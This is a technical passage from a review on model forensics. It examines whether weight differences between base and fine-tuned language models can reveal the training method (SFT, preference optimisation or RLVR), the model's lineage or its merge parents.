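Sometimes the base is missing but several models built from it are public. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that this can be enough if the developers used LoRA. Each merged model is then the same unknown matrix plus its own low-rank update:

$$W_i' = W + M_i, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le k$$

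Their method alternates between estimating the two parts:

1. Average all the fine-tuned matrices to get a first guess at $W$.
2. Subtract the guess from each model and keep only the strongest $k$ directions of the result as that model's $M_i$.
3. Subtract each $M_i$ from its model, average the results to get a better guess, and repeat from the second step.

An analyst who doesn't know the LoRA ranks can work them out from the differences between models. Subtracting one model's weights from another's cancels $W$, and the rank of the difference is normally the sum of the two LoRA ranks. If the three differences among three models have ranks of 24, 40 and 48, for example, the LoRA ranks must be 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues tested a general version of this method on hundreds of combinations and got every rank right.

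Researchers rebuilt the image generator Stable Diffusion from five fine-tunes, and the language model Mistral 7B from 12 SFT fine-tunes or 8 DPO ones. In the Mistral SFT case, the typical error per weight was about 6 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ from averaging the models. Such small errors imply that the merged weights had more precision than bf16, because rounding to bf16 alone would add an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to a weight near 0.01. Recovery from ordinary bf16 releases would therefore be less exact.

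Subtracting the rebuilt base from each model recovers its LoRA update, which allows the comparisons in the earlier sections. But the rebuilt base is whatever model the LoRA runs had in common. If they all started from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT, the rebuilt base includes the SFT changes, and subtracting it doesn't reveal them. A model from a different base is easy to spot because its difference from the others has full rank. Horwitz and colleagues confirmed this by mixing a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into a set built on version 1.5.

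Recovering the base from fully fine-tuned models remains unsolved, and Horwitz and colleagues call it probably the hardest case. The individual updates and the shared base matrix all have full rank, so nothing distinguishes the updates from the base. Averaging more models improves the estimate only slowly. If ten SFT models each moved 10% from the base in unrelated directions, their average would still be about 3% away from it. That error is many times larger than the reinforcement learning updates in the table above, so the estimate would be useless for studying them.

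### Working out which model descends from which

If possible relatives of an undocumented model are public, their weights can help place it in a family tree. The method in Horwitz and colleagues' family-tree study uses the distance between weights to decide which models to connect, since models separated by fewer fine-tuning steps have closer weights (with a correlation of 0.99 in a test tree of 21 models). To infer which of two connected models came first, it uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how many extreme values they contain, which tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning.

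On families of image classifiers, with 105 models in each test set, the method got both the link and its direction right for 94% of the models after full fine-tuning and 96% to 100% after LoRA, but only 83% when a set mixed the two. Using it requires knowing beforehand whether each model came from general pretraining or specialised fine-tuning. On five versions of Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, identifying version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 when the two are siblings.

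This method would have difficulty with language models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2 1B, the SFT checkpoint and the final model are almost equally far from the base, at about 9.80% and 9.81% of its norm. Distance would correctly pair the two with each other but would barely show which of them links to the base. The order would then depend on a change in kurtosis from updates of under half a percent, and that change may be too small to measure.

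Later methods are better at recognising related models. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute a similarity score from two checkpoints without running either model. On small test networks and GPT-2 models, every fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned or compressed descendant scored above every unrelated model. The score also correctly separated three public checkpoints related to LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated ones.

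Distilled models counted as unrelated to their teachers in this test because distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights. DeepSeek's distilled models therefore look like descendants of Qwen and Llama, not of R1. A lineage test can detect copied weights but not training on another model's answers.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, come closest to identifying the training method without the base model. Across more than 110 pairs of language models, the distribution of singular values separated models with independent origins and models from different families. The alignment of the models' strongest directions also distinguished models that shared a base but differed in the amount of data or the post-training procedure. Identifying a procedure is harder than telling two apart. An analyst would need reference models from the same base with known recipes, and would have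 to rule out the random seed as the cause of any difference, since it also shifted directions in Nikolich and colleagues' LoRA experiments.

A model may also have several parents, because developers sometimes average the weights of different fine-tunes. If the merged model is $W = \sum_i a_i W_i$ and the shares $a_i$ add up to 1, subtracting the common base gives

$$W - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i a_i\,(W_i - W_{\text{base}})$$

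If a model was made by merging others, its difference from the base is a blend of the parents' updates. Averaging an SFT model with a reinforcement-learned one would produce a dense update about half the size of the SFT update, so its sparsity would not reveal the reinforcement-learned parent.

If the parents are known, this equation gives their shares. *modelDNA* (2026) calculates them from samples of 100 to 300 megabytes per model, about 1/150 to 1/50 of the full download for a 7-billion-weight model. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true values. The tool also places undocumented models in a family tree, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

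## Can the training method be identified in a real case?

"Was it RLVR?" is too vague to test against a pair of checkpoints, because the name alone implies nothing about the weights until someone fixes the learning rate, the number of steps and the storage format. A testable question compares named recipes. An auditor might ask whether a model came from GRPO for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or from SFT on 100,000 prewritten answers at 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the same base in both cases. What matters is how much more probable the observed trace is under one recipe than under the other:

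$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{trace})}{P(B \mid \text{trace})} = \frac{P(\text{trace} \mid A)}{P(\text{trace} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the trace doesn't help to choose between the recipes, however striking it looks.

There are three questions an auditor could ask this way, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Did training change most of the stored weights or only some of them?
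- Was the method SFT, preference optimisation or RLVR?
- If it was reinforcement learning, which algorithm did the developer use?

### One threshold for the published pairs

Anyone with the base and fine-tuned weights can tell whether the update was dense or sparse by counting the weights that changed. Inferring the training method from that count is harder. A cutoff of 30% unchanged weights correctly separates Zhu and colleagues' three SFT models from their 12 RLVR models. The table below applies that cutoff and adds the pairs that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

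| Training | Pairs with under 30% unchanged | Pairs with over 30% unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers written by others | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 0 | 2 |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 16 |

The rule "sparse means reinforcement learning" now fails for 8 of the 24 sparse pairs. The two SFT exceptions are solid. Mukherjee and colleagues used a looser tolerance than Zhu and colleagues, which can raise the share of weights counted as unchanged by up to about 30 percentage points, but these models had 91.2% and 69.4% of weights unchanged and would stay above the cutoff without that increase. The two dense DPO models are less certain, because one figure may be a copying error and the other may include changes from an earlier SFT stage.

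A dense update is better evidence about the training method than a sparse one. None of the 16 reinforcement learning runs produced a dense update, so if the difference between two checkpoints is dense, reinforcement learning was probably not the only thing done between them.

No cutoff in the share of unchanged weights separates preference optimisation from reinforcement learning. In Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison, preference optimisation left 76.9% to 96.0% of weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 86.0%.

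### How far should a sparse update shift belief?

All twelve RLVR updates were sparse and none of the three SFT updates were, but three SFT models are too few to be conclusive. One correction for small samples adds an imaginary sparse update and an imaginary non-sparse update to each group. The estimated chance of a sparse update is then 13/14, or 93%, for RLVR and 1/5, or 20%, for SFT. The likelihood ratio is 4.6, so an analyst who started at 50% for RLVR should move to 82% after seeing a sparse update. With all the SFT and reinforcement learning pairs in the table, the chances are 94% for reinforcement learning and 30% for SFT, so the ratio is 3.1 and the analyst should move to 76%.

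These estimates assume that the mystery model resembles the published ones, including in its learning rate. The next table shows what happens when that assumption weakens. The inputs are illustrative. A sparse update has a 95% chance under RLVR, a 5% chance under SFT at the usual high learning rate and a 95% chance under SFT at a low one. If a quarter of SFT runs use a low rate, the chance of a sparse update under SFT is

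$$0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.95 = 0.275$$

and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.275, or about 3.5.

| Share of SFT runs at a low learning rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in RLVR, starting from 50% | Belief in RLVR, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 95% | 83% |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Half | 1.9 | 66% | 32% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 20% |

The last column is for an analyst who thinks SFT is four times as common as RLVR among models of this kind. If only a quarter of SFT runs use a low learning rate, that analyst would conclude from a sparse update that there is slightly less than a 50% chance that the model was trained with RLVR.

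The last row may be too pessimistic, since Tulu 3 70B's SFT used a low learning rate and still changed most of the weights. But a short supervised run can look sparse without an unusually low learning rate. Piskorz and colleagues' 150-step distillation runs left more than half of the weights unchanged even at the higher learning rate, so the 30% cutoff would misclassify all of them as reinforcement learning, including those trained on teacher-written text. The comparison is approximate because they used a different tolerance, 10⁻⁶.

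### One reinforcement learning algorithm or another

Sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, is no use for telling similar algorithms apart. In Zhu and colleagues' table, it was 79.9% for a GRPO model and 79.7% for a DAPO model, both trained from Qwen3-8B-Base.

The best evidence that algorithms leave different traces comes from Chen, Shang and Liu's study of model lineage. They compared models that another group had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO, DPO and RAFT. They say the models shared a dataset and had similar optimisation settings. For each matrix, they took the 256 strongest output directions before and after training and computed the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets. The score averages the three smallest cosines in each layer, then the three lowest layer averages for each type of matrix, so it reflects the parts of the model where the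 two sets are least aligned.

PPO lowered the score most clearly in the query matrices of the attention block, and RAFT lowered it in the feed-forward matrices. The key and value matrices stayed close to 1 under all three methods.

Chen, Shang and Liu call these differences geometric signatures of the algorithms, but their own control measurements give reasons for doubt:

| Change to the model | Overall score | Score after adding slight random noise to the weights |
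|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| DPO | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| DPO-Zero | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| PPO-Zero | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| RAFT-Zero | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 8-bit integers, no training | 0.947 | – |

The two DPO models' scores (0.957 and 0.992) are further apart than DPO's score is from PPO's or RAFT's. "Zero" probably means that training started directly from the base, in which case the ordinary DPO score also includes the effect of an SFT stage. Slight noise reversed the order of DPO and RAFT. Rounding a related model to 8-bit integers, without any training, disturbed the directions more than DPO, PPO or RAFT did.

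The pattern across matrix types isn't specific to training either. Deleting small weights and rounding weights to 4 bits also disturbed the query and feed-forward matrices but left the keys and values almost intact. Some matrices may be more sensitive to any change. The study compared one model per recipe, so it can't show whether a second PPO run would have the same profile.

The score also can't detect a small training stage that follows a large one. Tulu 3's SFT, DPO and final models scored 0.783, 0.783 and 0.787 against Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-14B, the two SFT models scored 0.360 and 0.358, and the reinforcement-learned one scored 0.356. But Chen, Shang and Liu compared them with the post-trained Qwen3-14B, so Alibaba's post-training probably dominates the comparison, as it probably did for Bai and colleagues and for Qi and colleagues.

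### Has anyone trained a classifier?

A classifier could combine many weak traces, and researchers have trained classifiers on weights for years. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) found that a small run of consecutive weights was enough to predict much about how a neural network was trained. Its classifiers identified the method of random initialisation most easily, followed by the activation function and the optimiser, and were less accurate at identifying the training data. Optimiser settings may therefore be easier to detect from weights than the training data or the objective.

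Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, built a more specialised network for analysing weights. A language model's weights can be rearranged without changing what it computes, for example by reordering its attention heads, so they represent the weights as a graph whose structure doesn't depend on the arrangement. From these graphs, the network predicted small language models' mixture of training text, whether they had been fine-tuned and which weights the fine-tuning had changed. It halved the error of earlier graph methods on the last task. The tasks didn't include identifying the fine-tuning method.

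The closest attempt to name the training objective is by Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

- ten trained with SFT on the preferred answers in a public preference dataset;
- eight trained with DPO to prefer the harmful answer in each pair, and six to prefer the unhelpful one;
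- ten built without training, by computing a direction in the model's activations and writing it into an adapter;
- four left over from a pilot study.

For every layer, Paul measured the update's size, its stable rank and similar summaries, and how closely its strongest output directions matched those of an average SFT adapter. Paul then trained a logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of these features, on 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest. It separated SFT from each kind of DPO with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is guessing.

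The perfect score is weak evidence that weights reveal the method:

- **Data and method changed together.** The SFT adapters learned from good answers and the DPO adapters learned to prefer bad ones. A classifier could succeed by detecting the content.
- **Content alone was enough.** The classifier also reached 1.00 between the two DPO groups, which share a loss, a learning rate and all other settings.
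- **The test sets were tiny.** They held two to five adapters per class.
- **The DPO adapters weren't independent.** Within each group, Paul used one random seed, one learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) and 200 examples, and varied mainly the number of steps. Adapters in the test set were probably close to being earlier or later versions of adapters in the training set.
- **Everything came from one base model.** Paul held out neither a base model nor a learning rate, and lists the single base among the study's limitations.

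When Paul applied the classifier to the adapters built without training, it failed completely, giving every one of them a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). Those adapters also made the model produce gibberish, so the failure may be weak evidence about other methods that work. But it shows that a classifier that does well on one collection may not do well on another.

In the pilot study, after 600 steps of DPO, the size, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of the SFT average. The classifier relied mostly on output directions, whose average weight was about ten times that of the rank and shape measures. This agrees with Nikolich and colleagues' finding that output directions are the most repeatable part of a LoRA update.

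No published study appears to have trained a classifier to tell SFT, preference optimisation and RLVR apart using full weight updates, then tested it on base models and learning rates absent from its training data. The accuracy of such a classifier in a real case is therefore unknown.

### Does running both models add information?

Someone who has both sets of weights can also run both models on the same text and compare their internal activations, predictions and test scores.

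**Shared features.** *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and, separately, with reinforcement learning on the same dataset. It then used a sparse crosscoder, a small network that learns one list of features from which it can rebuild the activations of several models. Each feature $k$ has a vector $d_k$ for each model, and comparing their lengths shows which model the feature belongs to:

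$$\text{score}_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A feature with length 2 in both models scores 0.5 and is shared, while one with length 1 in the base model and 9 in the tuned model scores 0.9 and is mostly new. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either method. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stabilised. Reinforcement learning made fewer changes but kept making them throughout training.

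This is a difference of degree, so an auditor with one model trained by an unknown method would need to know how many new features to expect from each method. That number probably depends on the learning rate and length of training, as the number of changed weights does. The difference in timing might be more distinctive, but the auditor would need checkpoints from the middle of training to see it.

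A difference between a base and a tuned model means little if rerunning the same recipe would change it a lot. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by running each recipe several times with different seeds. They recorded which features in layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B were active together with which features in layer 22 over 500 prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the share of their combined links that appear in only one of them.

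| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs further from the base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
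| GRPO and a variant, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changed the model by more than the variation between reruns. The change from DPO was at the edge of its rerun variation, and the change from GRPO was within its own, although the GRPO model had become more accurate at its task. Rebuilding the links on a different type of GPU also moved them about as far as changing the seed did.

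At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the eight runs would separate this completely at most one time in 35, so the two recipes do produce different activations. But Chen, Le and colleagues used LoRA for SFT and DPO, and trained all the weights with GRPO. They also used only 900 function-calling examples for SFT. We can't tell from their data whether the loss, the text or the size of the steps caused the gap. A small distance from the base also can't distinguish DPO from GRPO.

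Their comparison with the base model ruled out one apparent sign of reinforcement learning. A few features received a large share of the total link strength in the GRPO model, but the base was just as concentrated, with its top 1% of features receiving 42.7%. An analyst who looked only at the final model could have attributed this concentration to GRPO, when it came from pretraining.

*Sparse but Critical* compared the next-token probabilities of base models and models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The probabilities differed at only a few decision points. Inserting a few of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and inserting a few base tokens into the RLVR model's answers removed it. Where the models differed, RLVR usually raised the probability of a token that was already among the base model's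 likely choices.

An analyst could check a mystery model for this pattern. The test's usefulness depends on how often gentle SFT or DPO also produces it, which the main analyses don't show because they compare reinforcement-learned models only with their bases. RLVR methods differed in how often they introduced tokens that were very unlikely under the base model. These differences could eventually help distinguish reinforcement learning algorithms, but nobody seems to have used them this way.

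Developers often associate SFT with forgetting, the loss of abilities the base model had. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depended more on the learning rate than on whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Their students' average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Because a high learning rate can cause both forgetting and dense updates, the two shouldn't count as independent evidence for SFT.

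### Each trace and its other causes

| Trace | What it suggests | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Most stored weights unchanged | Small or inconsistent steps, as in RLVR and much preference optimisation | SFT at a low learning rate, for a short time or on the model's own answers; coarse storage formats; training without a 32-bit copy |
| Nearly all stored weights changed | SFT | DPO on unfamiliar text; several stages combined; the wrong base; files in different number formats |
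| The same weights changed as in a known RLVR run | The same starting model | Small weights crossing rounding boundaries more easily, under any method |
| A sharp drop after the same number of singular values in every matrix | LoRA, with any loss | Discarding weak directions after ordinary training |
| Low stable rank | Very little about the method | Fewer steps; scrambled text; subtracting an unrelated model |
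| One amplified direction recovers most of the gain | RLVR | Possibly any small update |
| The base model's strongest directions barely rotate | RLVR | Any small update, including DPO and gentle SFT |
| Much of the update rescales existing directions | Heavy distillation, on the evidence of two models | Unknown, because too few models show it |
| Output directions match those of a known LoRA run | The same data and a similar loss | A wrong base shared by both comparisons |
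| Embeddings and output head identical to the base | LoRA or deliberate freezing | Possibly rounding, if the updates were very small |
| Certain embedding rows changed much more than others | Tokens that the training text contained | Shared input and output embeddings |
| Different matrix types disturbed by different amounts | Possibly PPO or RAFT | Rounding, deleting small weights, random noise |
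| Many new specialised features | SFT | Possibly a higher learning rate or longer training |
| Activations further from the base than reruns are from each other | SFT more than DPO or light GRPO | Narrow training data; a change of graphics chip |
| Predictions differ from the base at only a few tokens | RLVR | Possibly any gentle training; nobody has compared the methods |
| Loss of unrelated abilities | SFT | A high learning rate, whoever wrote the text |
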